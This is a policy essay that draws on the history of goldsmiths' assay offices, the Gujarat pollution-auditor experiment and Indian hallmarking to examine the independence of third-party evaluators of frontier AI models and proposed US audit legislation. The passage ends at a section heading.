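A regulator with no budget leaves the boxes unopened, but funding can also compromise a tester, depending on its source. Goldsmiths paid for the assaying of their own work and ran the London office that did it. Under the 1701 Act printed in Statutes of the Realm, they also elected the assayers in towns such as York and Exeter. Buyers trusted the marks enough for forgers to copy them, although this arrangement seems to invite capture, in which a checking body comes to serve those it checks. AI developers now choose most of their own outside evaluators, so it helps to know what kept the goldsmiths fairly honest and what else they used their power for.

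### Goldsmiths judging goldsmiths

Goldsmiths in the same town shared a reputation. A customer who found that his spoons were bad became warier of every silversmith in the street. Suppose a dishonest workshop saves £10 a year by diluting its silver, and the resulting distrust costs the town's 100 workshops £100 in lost sales, spread evenly. The cheat bears only £1 of that and comes out £9 ahead, while the other 99 lose £99 between them. If *g* is the cheat's gain, *L* the loss to the whole trade and *n* the number of workshops, cheating pays when

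*g* > *L* / *n*

The trade as a whole loses whenever *L* is greater than *g*, so its members had good reason to pay somebody to catch the cheats among them.

The goldsmiths' shared reputation also gave them a reason to keep scandals quiet. A guild benefits when its wardens break a substandard cup, as long as the public doesn't find out. Christian Reid, who misled Parliament about Newcastle's safeguards, may have been protecting his fellow goldsmiths as well as himself.

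Kings and parliaments therefore made the Company's officers pay when bad work passed, rather than relying on reputation alone. Later laws also limited what officers could do unwatched. The Plate Assay Act of 1783, in the Irish Statute Book, required Dublin's punches to be kept in boxes that nobody could empty without a warden and an assayer present. For gold, at least two wardens had to watch the stamping. Wardens and assayers could still collude, so the Act also dealt with assayers who stamped plate with the wardens' connivance.

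Goldsmiths also understood the work. The same Irish Act let a warden or assayer who had been a working goldsmith or silversmith decide whether a piece of gold contained more solder than it needed. He could also turn away a piece he thought too unfinished to stamp. But these were matters of opinion, and a competitor could more easily be unfair about them than about the weight of a gold bead.

Testing gave the guild power over people it wanted to keep out. Wardens who entered a workshop to look for bad silver also saw their rival's stock and designs. They could keep outsiders' work off the legal market by refusing to mark it, however good it was. In the early eighteenth century, London goldsmiths complained that immigrant silversmiths, many of them Huguenot refugees from France, were working for miserable rates. The Company also heard that Paul de Lamerie, himself from a Huguenot family, had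 got foreigners' work marked at the Hall as if it were his own. That complaint was about who made the silver, which may have been good.

Economic historians disagree about which of these purposes mattered more. Bo Gustafsson argued in 1987 that quality control was central to medieval craft guilds, because buyers needed a guarantee for goods they could not judge. In a related argument about brand names before the Industrial Revolution, Gary Richardson holds that guilds gave a town's goods recognisable features, so distant customers could identify them and the makers had a joint reputation to lose. Sheilagh Ogilvie's *The European Guilds* (2019) is the most thorough case against this view. She concludes that guilds mainly served their own members by limiting competition, that their inspections were often cursory and their penalties weak, and that merchants and town governments could police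 quality without them.

London's goldsmiths fit parts of both accounts. In orders from the 1670s, the wardens complained that goldsmiths were ignoring them, which supports Ogilvie's view of enforcement. But the goldsmiths are a favourable case for her opponents, because a second assayer could check an assay and the law punished officers who passed bad work. A weavers' guild had much more freedom to favour its friends when judging whether cloth was well made.

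The industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed would be the closest AI equivalent of the Goldsmiths' Company. If it had three members, each might bear a third of the damage that another's disaster did to the industry's reputation, compared with a hundredth for each workshop in the workshop example. This would give the companies a strong reason to police one another. But three companies can also easily agree to be lenient with one another, and they might agree on tests that a new competitor could not afford to pass.

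### Birmingham asks for its own office

Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer of buckles, buttons and other small metal goods, had wanted to make silver plate since at least 1763, but silver became an important part of his business only in the mid-1770s. Quickenden's *Boulton and Fothergill Silver* gives the lack of a local assay office as one reason. The nearest was in Chester, 72 miles away. In a 1771 letter quoted in *Matthew Boulton (1728-1809) and Birmingham Assay Office*, Boulton wrote that he was "very desirous of becoming a great silversmith", but would not do so on the scale he had planned unless Birmingham got a "marking hall".

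Distance was one objection to using somebody else's office, and the risk of being copied was presumably another. According to Birmingham City Council, buckle makers had to send their patterns to London and thought it dangerous to do so. Even an honest test could therefore harm a maker if his rivals ran the office.

Boulton lobbied his aristocratic customers and sent a printed memorial to members of the House of Commons. According to Revolutionary Players' summary of the memorial, he conceded that London and other towns with assay offices might object. But he argued that Birmingham was not close to any particular market for silver, so its makers could take business from those towns only by working better and more cheaply. He said the older towns should compete on price and quality instead of relying on their privileges.

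London's goldsmiths had good commercial reasons to fight Boulton. The same compilation gives the price of one of his candlestick patterns, made from machine-stamped parts, as £17 2s, compared with £44 11s for a version cast in London. Boulton's used 38 ounces of silver and London's 108, so his cost slightly more per ounce (9s against 8s 3d) but far less overall. The London goldsmiths warned Parliament about fraud, and they may have meant it, but they would have lost trade even if every candlestick from Birmingham had been up to standard, because an assay tests the purity of the silver and not how much of it is used.

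Parliament approved both new offices but did not hand them over to the local trade. Sheffield Assay Office's *A Detailed History* describes the arrangements there:

- Thirty local men, including the Earl of Effingham, became "Guardians of the Standard of Wrought Plate" and supervised the office.
- Fewer than ten of them could be silversmiths.
- The assay master took his oath before the Master of the Royal Mint.
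- The office could not make a profit, and the makers' fees had to cover its costs.

The guardians chose the wardens, assayers and other officers, according to Dickens Journals Online. If all thirty guardians attended and the nine silversmiths among them voted together, the silversmiths would have needed seven other votes for a majority. They would have needed fewer if the earl and other busy men stayed away while the silversmiths came to every meeting.

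Revolutionary Players explains that Birmingham's guardians were chosen either for their standing in the region or for their knowledge of plate. Boulton, one of the first trade guardians, was also the first maker to submit silver when the office opened on 31 August 1773, and the first to have some of it returned smashed because it was below standard. The office was evidently willing to embarrass its most powerful supporter, though it had a special reason to look strict in its first weeks because it had just opened over London's objections.

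The Sheffield office was short of money at first because it charged by weight, which suited heavy London plate but not the light wares that Sheffield stamped out by machine. It had to mark more than 100 knife handles for fivepence. For its first eleven years it survived by borrowing heavily from local silversmiths, so the people whose work it tested were also its creditors. A lender who disliked a verdict could have asked for his money back. Nothing suggests that one did, but limiting the number of silversmiths among the guardians could not prevent this kind of pressure. In 1784 a new Act let the office charge for small articles by the piece, and its finances recovered.

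The assay master, a Londoner called Daniel Bradbury, also had an outside income. The office opened on Mondays and Thursdays, and he could open it on a third day for private assays, presumably for some of the same silversmiths.

Much of this structure survives. Birmingham Assay Office's *Wardens & Guardians* still identifies the trade guardians in its list of members. The office is a company without share capital, so it has no shareholders who would profit from lenient marking.

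### When a rival makes a good judge

The jurors at the Trial of the Pyx were also goldsmiths, but they judged the Mint's work rather than their own trade's, and the Master of the Mint did not choose them. Goldsmiths took coin in payment, melted it for metal and, in the seventeenth century, held it for customers as bankers, so bad coin cost them money. They did not compete with the Mint to sell coins, so they had no customers to win by condemning good ones.

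Their interests could still bias them, though towards strictness. In the dispute over the trial plate of 1707, the goldsmiths wanted the Mint to meet a standard that they refused to accept for their own wares. Newton might well have preferred a more lenient jury, but the public was probably safer with this one, because a debased coinage would have harmed everyone who used money, while a trial plate that was slightly too pure cost merchants comparatively little.

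Rivals are more useful for finding faults than for giving verdicts. In 1773, London and Birmingham each had a reason to expose frauds that the other would have hidden, and a parliamentary committee could weigh the accusations. Rivalry worked less well when one side had power over the other. From 1784, Sheffield kept the register of makers' marks for silver-plated goods produced within 100 miles, an area that included Birmingham. The two towns frequently quarrelled over this monopoly, and Sheffield occasionally threatened to prosecute Birmingham makers for using unregistered marks.

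In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Each had the skill to find weaknesses and a commercial reason to look for them, but each also knew that the other was testing its models in return, which was a reason to be lenient. A developer also will not show a competitor its training methods or unreleased models, for much the same reason that the buckle makers disliked sending patterns to London. A rival can therefore contribute tests of public models, with prompts and transcripts that a neutral evaluator can check, but it should not decide whether a model passes.

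### The experiment in Gujarat

Few studies have measured what happens when a company stops choosing and paying its own auditor. The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study carried out with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured their emissions.

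Factories could shop around for a cheap, favorable report, even though the written rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose his certificate. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper one in a typical textile plant should have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

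The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use him.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the rechecks but not where they would happen.
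4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty between the two groups.

| Result | Old system | New system |
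|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for dust, but in the rechecks 59% of readings exceeded it. Auditors seem to have chosen passing figures that were high enough to look real.

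The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which is hard to explain if biased auditing comes from bad character.

Factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution under the new system was lower by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by the regulator's use of its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, which meant that accurate reports gave the dirtiest factories the most reason to change.

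The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. The accuracy bonus and the rechecks may both have helped, since reported pollution jumped when the bonus began at the start of the second year, and auditors under the old system became more accurate after a surprise recheck. But neither comparison was randomised. About 30% of the factories filed no audit report in a given year under either system, and two years may be too short for auditors and recheckers to learn to collude. The estimated effect on pollution also shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, though the researchers think those readings were genuine. They estimate very tentatively that the reforms cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

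Duflo and colleagues knew of no other market in which the audited company did not hire its auditor directly. The Trial of the Pyx was an old exception, though it was not really a market.

### What ties AI evaluators to developers

A frontier developer usually chooses its outside evaluator, decides what that evaluator may see and can end the arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own embedded evaluators, and the six companies in the White House accord will pick their own auditors.

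Testers can also depend on developers for model access and computing. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they have given it free model access and computing credits. The credits matter more as tests get longer. If one run of a long task costs $20, the 3,000 runs needed for a good chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand fault cost $60,000. A developer that supplies the credits can shrink the sample by supplying fewer.

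Access is worth even more to an evaluator than computing. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that the amount of access an evaluator gets shapes its entire method. A nonprofit funded by donations also needs findings to show its donors, and it cannot produce many about a developer that has stopped cooperating. Access therefore makes an evaluator depend on the developer, much as a fee would, though it does not appear in the accounts.

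Accenture, one of the firms Anthropic picked, has a more conventional conflict of interest. In December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies, and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use it. Its evaluators may be candid, but the firm would risk much more than its evaluation fee if they angered Anthropic.

People also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. People who have worked at a lab know where unfavorable results are likely to turn up, just as a former goldsmith could judge solder. But they may also own shares in the company or have friends whose work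 they are reviewing. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer next year has an even stronger reason to soften criticism, and a register of shareholdings won't show that conflict.

### The open letter and the bill

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, more than 100 people set out terms for doing so in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of Transluce, METR and other evaluation organisations. Those organisations would benefit if companies had to embed more evaluators on better terms, so the letter partly describes how the evaluation industry would like to work, though most of its conditions would also help the public.

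In the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act would meet some of these conditions by law.

| The letter's condition | What the bill would provide | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent: developers do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and do not tie pay to findings | For the yearly compliance audit, no financial interest in either direction and no pay tied to results; IVOs must be independent of the AI industry and report their funding | The developer still chooses and pays |
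| Several evaluators with different expertise work at each company | One compliance auditor and, at the largest developers, one IVO, which may subcontract | A routine second opinion on the same question |
| Evaluators publish their methods, access and findings, with only temporary redactions, and can speak directly to the board | A public summary and a redacted report within 30 days, including the methods used | A right to reach the board; a time limit on redactions |
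| Developers cannot retaliate through lawsuits or loss of funding | Broad immunity for IVOs if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe | Protection from being replaced, or sued by the developer over an unflattering report |
| Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees | Timely access to everything "reasonably necessary" | Employee-level access as the benchmark |

The explicit ban on tying pay to results covers only the compliance auditor. IVOs would make the harder and more consequential judgements, but the bill leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations. Those regulations could include the same ban, and it would be strange to omit it.

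Under such a ban, an auditor still hopes to have its contract renewed. Suppose it earns a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer and would normally keep the contract for another five years, earning $1 million in total. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, the auditor loses an expected $500,000 by writing it, even though the fee for the report was fixed in advance.

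Under the bill, as in Gujarat's old system, the state would approve auditors and could disqualify them for false reports, but the companies being audited would choose and pay them. Gujarat also limited each engagement to three years, which the bill does not, and auditors still falsely passed 29% of readings. AI auditors would work for a handful of famous clients under much closer public attention, so they might value their reputations more. But Duflo and colleagues warn that recent American history gives little reason to trust reputation alone, even in markets with only a few large auditors.

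One provision of the bill comes close to the Gujarat rechecks by letting the Under Secretary of Commerce order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Assessors would have to expect someone to repeat their work if the official ordered these assessments often, at random, and from a different IVO, but the bill doesn't require any of that. It would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on how independent the IVOs were in practice. Those reports could expose capture, though perhaps not quickly.

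The immunity clause departs furthest from the goldsmiths' practice of making officers pay for their mistakes. Under the bill, people harmed by a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct was the cause. Without some protection, few firms would risk assessing a model that might cause a billion dollars of damage, but this clause would leave a careless IVO with little to fear except losing its licence. A fixed penalty for careless work, large enough to hurt the firm but not to bankrupt it, would be closer to the goldsmiths' practice.

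The letter also has a gap, because it lets developers choose their evaluators. It does call for funding that evaluators can rely on even after an unflattering report, which a central pool could provide. It also acknowledges that its conditions need to become standard and enforceable, and gives AEF-1 as an example of a standard that defines such terms. It says AEF-1 already has early adopters and points to work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all of which are evaluators. If only evaluators adopt a standard, they can cite it when negotiating with a developer, but the developer can still look for a less demanding evaluator.

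### Who should control access

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and also signed the letter, objects to a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports. She thinks this biases the results and makes them hard to compare or apply elsewhere.

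Bringing in outsiders does not automatically fix the problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior. A developer that controls access can produce the same result without dishonesty by inviting excellent evaluators to study the questions it is least worried about.

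The companies can reasonably defend assessing their own models. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes a process in which a company's own staff assess first what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can confirm the results, add independence and supply missing expertise at either stage, "where appropriate". Insiders know the systems best, and each additional person with deep access increases the risk that secrets or model weights will leak. An outsider who sees only part of the system may also overestimate a danger.

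These are good arguments for background checks, secure rooms and a chance for the developer to correct mistakes. They are much weaker arguments for letting the developer decide which evaluators get access and which questions are appropriate, because a developer can require evaluators to follow security rules without choosing them.

A central pool would separate the two decisions at a modest cost. If each of the six companies in the accord needed a $1 million audit, and a second team repeated a fifth of the work, the total would be $7.2 million, or $1.2 million per company. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could take the same readings. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and a specialist in biological weapons can't replace one in deceptive AI behaviour. The draw would have to be within each specialism and exclude anyone with a conflict of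 interest, which might leave only one candidate. An evaluator also needs months to learn a developer's systems, so assignments should last two or three years, perhaps without renewal.

The accuracy bonus is probably the part to leave out. In Gujarat, a second reading of the same chimney was a fair measure of its actual emissions. But two evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and if they were paid a bonus for agreeing, they would learn to guess each other's answers.

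Developers would also try to influence whoever ran the pool. A government office might go easy on its own country's companies. A board modelled on the Sheffield guardians, with a minority of members from the industry, would have the necessary expertise without giving developers control. It would need a quorum of outside members, so that industry members could not win votes when too few outsiders attended, and a fee high enough that it never had to borrow from the companies it was checking.

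## Competing offices, foreign marks and makers who mark their own goods

British jewellers choose which assay office tests their goods rather than being assigned one. They can send one packet to Birmingham and the next to Edinburgh, or switch offices because of price, delays or a verdict they disliked. In India, more than 1,600 private testing centres compete for jewellers' business, while American buyers mostly rely on the maker's own stamp. AI developers may soon have similar choices, both between auditors and between jurisdictions.

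### Four offices competing for packets

In 2009 Birmingham marked 36% of the articles hallmarked in Britain, London and Edinburgh 23% each, and Sheffield 18%, according to the British Hallmarking Council's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 December 2009* (2010). Makers probably don't just use the nearest office, since Edinburgh marked 37% of the country's silver but only 7% of its gold.

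The Council sets maximum charges, and the offices can compete on price below them. In 2009 the maximum for a gold article was 45p plus 1.5p a gram, or 51p for a 4-gram ring, with a minimum of £20 a parcel. A dishonest maker would have gained more from a lenient office than from any discount. Gold then cost roughly £20 a gram, so making that ring 10 parts per thousand short of gold would have saved him 80p, more than the whole fee.

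All four offices apply the same legal standard, and the Royal Mint inspects them. Its inspections in 2009 found their work satisfactory, so competition had not visibly lowered standards. But hallmarking had fallen from 35.2 million articles in 2003 to 16.2 million, and the offices were cutting jobs, which gave them more reason to please their remaining customers.

Assay offices compete partly on convenience. In 2013 the British Hallmarking Council let the Birmingham office open a branch on the premises of Hockley Mint, a local jewellery manufacturer, and let the London office open one at Allied Gold. Rings marked there don't have to be sent away. However, a branch inside a factory presumably has one main customer, and the office loses the branch's income if that customer leaves. Its staff also work beside the people whose rings they test, as embedded AI evaluators work beside the developers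 whose models they test. The Council has to approve each branch, and by 2018 it had introduced new procedures for monitoring and revalidating branches, according to its *annual report and accounts for the year ended 31 December 2018* (2019).

### India's private centres

India made gold hallmarking compulsory in stages, starting with 256 districts on 23 June 2021 and adding 32 in April 2022 and 55 in September 2023. Retail Jeweller India, citing government figures, reports that the number of hallmarking centres has since grown from 945 to 1,622, and the number of registered jewellers from 34,647 to 194,039. The number of registered jewellers per centre therefore rose from about 37 to about 120.

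The Department of Consumer Affairs describes opening a centre as a "market driven activity". Private entrepreneurs open centres where they judge there is enough demand, and registered jewellers can use any centre. The regulator, the Bureau of Indian Standards, recognises the centres and audits them. This system is the closest large precedent for licensed private AI testers.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Revised Guidelines for Recognition & Operation of Assaying & Hallmarking Centres* (2026) forbid a centre to turn away any registered jeweller and require it to test jewellery in order of arrival. If an X-ray test shows that an article is more than 5 parts per thousand below its declared fineness, the centre returns it unmarked. That rule does not stop the jeweller from taking the same article to another centre. If each centre had an independent 20% chance of missing the fault, the jeweller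 would have a 67% chance of getting a hallmark within five attempts.

A dishonest jeweller would do even better by finding a careless centre and staying with it. Suppose nine centres in a city each catch 95% of bad packets and a tenth catches only 10%. If bad packets were spread evenly, the ten centres together would catch 86.5% of them. If every dishonest jeweller used the careless centre, the ten together would catch only 10%, even though the other nine were still careful.

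The Bureau can look for careless centres by testing jewellery they have already marked. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution (2018) told parliament that officials took samples from registered jewellers to test in the Bureau's laboratories, and made surprise visits to centres. Under the 2026 guidelines, the consequences for a gold centre depend on how far a sample falls short.

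| Shortfall, in parts per thousand | Consequence for the centre |
|---|---|
| More than 40 | Cancellation of its recognition |
| More than 10, up to 40 | Suspension for a first failure |
| More than 2, up to 10 | Advice to correct the fault; cancellation if over half of its samples in two years have failed, with at least five tested |

If a centre has had no suspension for failed samples in the past two years, the penalty under the last rule is suspension instead of cancellation. A third suspension within three years leads to cancellation.

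These rules became more lenient in June 2026. Previously, a shortfall of more than 5 parts per thousand was enough for immediate suspension. Repeat fire assays usually agree within about half a part, so measurement error can't justify an allowance of 10 parts, although solder and differences between articles in a packet might explain some shortfalls. The "over half" rule is also generous. If 30% of a centre's articles were slightly short, the chance of finding more than half the samples short would be 16% with five samples and 5% with ten.

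The centres also keep little evidence for anyone to recheck. They keep the check pieces from their last 30 assays but return the gold left over from testing the jewellery to the jeweller. For the English diet, by contrast, the office kept metal from the articles it had passed.

Surveillance has fallen well short of the rules. A draft by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, found that more than 43% of the required audits of hallmarking centres had not taken place, according to Business Today's *2,194 gold hallmarking audits missed in five years* (2026). The Bureau is also supposed to inspect every registered jeweller at least once a year (Punjab Kesari, 2026, in Hindi), but the auditor found that more than four in five shops had not been inspected for years (Madhyamam, 2026, in Malayalam).

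The Bureau was visiting too few jewellers even before hallmarking became compulsory. In 2010–11 it visited 412 against a target of 789, according to Business Today. Expansion has made this problem much harder to solve. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Hallmarking overview* explains that a jeweller can now register online instantly, without paying or uploading a document. Visiting 194,039 jewellers once a year would take almost 800 inspections every working day.

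A newspaper experiment in Jodhpur suggests that some adulterated gold passes hallmarking. Business Standard's *Gold jewellery passes hallmark test despite adulteration* (2026) describes how reporters from *Dainik Bhaskar*, working with a jeweller, mixed 1 gram of rhenium powder into 7.83 grams of pure gold. They also added other metals, and the finished ornament weighed 9.58 grams and was 81.7% gold. A hallmarking centre reportedly marked it as 22-carat, which should be 91.6% gold. An X-ray machine in a showroom gave a reading of 93.7% gold, with silver and copper making up virtually all the rest.

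The reporters paid ₹5,000 for powder that replaced gold worth nearly ₹13,000 at the price they assumed, so the fraud could be profitable. But this was one ornament, and the result doesn't show that the centre was careless. If the usual methods can't detect rhenium, a strict centre might have passed it too, and stopping jewellers from choosing their centre wouldn't help.

Some sellers don't use a centre at all. The Sentinel's *Assam* (2026) reports that in November 2026 officials seized 24.42 grams of gold jewellery with allegedly fake hallmarks from a showroom in Bijni.

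### Marks from other countries

A maker who exports may need to satisfy several countries' rules, and a separate test in each would be slow and expensive. The Vienna Convention, a treaty signed in November 1972, lets authorised assay offices in its member countries strike a common control mark, a pair of scales with the fineness number. Other members accept the marked article without testing it again, though they can make spot checks and don't have to allow the sale of metal below their own minimum fineness. A country can accept a foreign office's finding that a ring is 375 gold and still forbid shops to sell it as gold.

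The common mark has saved a lot of repeat testing. British offices put it on about 7.7 million articles in 2009, nearly half of everything they marked.

Foreign hallmarks can also gain recognition under EU law. In *Houtwipper*, a 1994 case that arose from a Dutch prosecution over jewellery without Dutch hallmarks, the European Court of Justice ruled that a country that requires independent hallmarking must accept articles hallmarked by an independent body in another member state, provided the mark gives buyers equivalent information in a form they can understand. The two countries' safeguards for independence need not be identical. Each country can decide whether to let its own manufacturers mark their goods. A country that requires an independent body does not have to accept a foreign manufacturer's own mark, because a small change in the amount of precious metal can greatly affect a maker's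 profit.

This did not settle what would happen if an independent office worked where its government could not easily supervise it. By 2009 the Dutch office Waarborg was striking the Netherlands' national hallmark inside factories in China and Thailand. The British Hallmarking Council objected that Waarborg had not followed procedures the British authorities considered necessary, and took steps to withdraw recognition of its mark. It also complained that the law prevented British offices from offering the same service.

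Parliament removed that restriction in 2013. The Council then let the Sheffield office open a branch overseas, and British hallmarks were struck abroad for the first time, according to the London Assay Office. Under a 2014 policy, these marks looked the same as those struck in Britain, so a customer couldn't tell where the test had taken place. Within about five years, competition had led Britain to allow the practice it had worried about in 2009, although British offices still needed the Council's approval for each branch.

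The Czech Republic had meanwhile refused to recognise any of Waarborg's marks, because those struck in Asia were identical to those struck in the Netherlands. In *Commission v Czech Republic* (2016), the European Court of Justice accepted that a country could generally distrust hallmarks struck outside the EU. But it ruled that rejecting all of Waarborg's marks went too far, since the Czech authorities could have asked importers for documents showing where the office had struck them.

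The ruling prompted the British Hallmarking Council to review its policy. In 2018 it decided that British hallmarks struck overseas must look different from those struck in the UK. The Council says that since May 2020 the official notice that jewellers display has had to include the overseas mark.

### Makers who stamp their own gold

The United States has no compulsory outside test. The National Gold and Silver Stamping Act of 1906 doesn't require a maker to state the fineness, but if a maker stamps "14K" on a ring and sells it across state lines, the stamp must be accurate within a tolerance. The original tolerance for articles without solder was half a carat, so a maker could sell 13½-carat gold as 14-carat and save 3.6% of the gold. Congress later reduced the tolerance to 3 parts per thousand, or 7 for articles with solder.

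Other amendments made false stamps easier to trace and punish. A maker who stamps the fineness must now add a trademark, and customers and competitors can sue over a false stamp. Self-marked gold also gets tested if someone sells it to a pawnbroker or refiner, who will lose money by trusting a false stamp. If the stamp is false, the trademark identifies the maker. But a buyer who never sells the gold may never learn that its stamp is false.

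It is hard to say whether this leaves Americans with worse gold than the British, because comparable surveys are rare. In 2009, officers from 120 British Trading Standards departments visited 1,064 of 7,866 jewellers and 1,175 of 13,236 other shops that sold jewellery. They found 3,127 unhallmarked articles described as precious metal, but an article without a hallmark may still contain as much gold as the seller claims. The Jodhpur experiment measured missing gold, but in an ornament that the reporters had adulterated themselves. Neither source shows how much of the gold on sale is below standard.

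For a proper survey, researchers would buy similar rings at random in several countries and assay them all by the same method. They would need about 430 rings from each country to have a good chance of distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 10% one. Even a clear difference might have causes other than the marking rules, because countries also differ in their tolerances, their courts and how often people resell gold.

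India's gradual introduction of compulsory hallmarking offered a better comparison. Researchers could have bought rings in one group of districts before and after the rules took effect, and at the same times in districts where the rules did not yet apply. This would have removed many national differences, though not all local ones, since the first phase covered districts that already had a hallmarking centre. The international comparison shows that a large jewellery trade can survive with or without outside testing, but it does not show which arrangement gives buyers the purest gold.

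### Safety reports as self-marking

An AI developer's own safety report is a form of self-marking. California's SB 53 treats it somewhat as American law treats a gold stamp, because it forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53, whereas a jeweller's customers and competitors can sue on their own.

Self-marking is also weaker for AI because outsiders can check less. A rival can buy a ring and assay it, but buying access to a model does not let a rival examine its training data or the developer's internal safeguards. Developers' reports are therefore most credible on what outsiders can test through the public product, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and least credible on models used only inside the company, which outsiders cannot test.

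### Developers who choose their auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose its own licensed IVO. Before any testing, it could ask several IVOs about their methods and hire the one whose tests its model was most likely to pass. If it could also drop an IVO after an unfavourable draft, it could try another. With three IVOs, each with an independent 20% chance of missing a serious fault, it would have a 49% chance of finding one that missed the fault.

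The government could revoke a careless IVO's licence. India's regulator has a similar power over its hallmarking centres, but it missed many of the audits that would have shown when to use that power.

Random assignment would remove the reward for leniency, as it appeared to do in the Gujarat experiment. In the city with ten hallmarking centres, it would raise the share of bad packets caught from 10% to 86.5%, even if no centre improved. But it would remove evaluators' incentive to attract clients by working faster or developing better tests. A regulator could preserve some of that incentive by assigning more work to IVOs that found more planted faults in blind trials and raised fewer false alarms.

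Minimum standards would let developers keep their choice of auditor while preventing the worst audits. In Britain, the Council can give assay offices directions about equipment and procedures. AI benchmarks stop being useful too quickly for a fixed list of tests, so it would be better to set minimums for the auditor's access to the model, the number of test runs and the time spent on the work. Even then, two IVOs could follow the same rules and one could interpret the results much more leniently. A regulator can also lower the minimum under pressure from the industry or to save money. The circular that relaxed India's suspension threshold also cut the standard audit of a new centre from four auditor-days to two.

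A simpler remedy is to require developers to tell the regulator whenever they hire an IVO, before testing begins. If a developer later changed IVOs, the developer and the old IVO would both have to explain why, and the new IVO would receive the old one's findings. American listed companies already have to disclose a change of financial auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. This rule would work even with only two or three IVOs, when random assignment would be difficult. It wouldn't expose a developer that chose a lenient IVO from the start, so minimum standards would still be necessary.

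### Audits that cross borders

Developers may also be able to choose between jurisdictions, since states such as Illinois and California will have different rules on audits. Hallmarking limits this choice by applying the rules of the place where a ring is sold, so a maker can't escape them by moving his workshop. An AI law would limit it in the same way if it applied where people use a model, not only where the developer has its offices.

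A national licence would remove the choice between states. The Obernolte–Trahan discussion draft would combine a three-year suspension of state laws on AI model development with federal licensing of IVOs. However, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the IVO requirement would also expire after three years. Developers would still face different rules abroad.

Mutual recognition could spare regulators from repeating an audit that takes months. Following *Houtwipper*, a European regulator could accept an American IVO's report if the IVO was independent of the developer and had tested the same version of the model with equivalent access. A company's own safety report would not qualify. As under the Vienna Convention, the regulator could accept the measurements but apply its own standard to them. If an IVO found that a model completed 17% of a set of dangerous tasks,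 one country might allow its release while another required more safeguards based on the same result.

Developers could go to the country with the most obliging auditors and use the resulting report everywhere else. Spot checks would help, as they do for gold. Auditors should also state in each report who licensed them, which rules they worked under and what they were allowed to see. A regulator could then reject an audit done under weak supervision without repeating the Czech Republic's mistake and rejecting everything that auditor had done elsewhere.

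## Public trials, published verdicts and how often to test

A regulator can reject a badly supervised foreign audit only if the report describes how the auditor worked, and AI developers often have a say in what such reports disclose. The Master of the Mint had less say in what was disclosed about his coins. At the Trial of the Pyx, he watched a jury test them, and an official then read out the jury's verdict.

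### Two days in 1707

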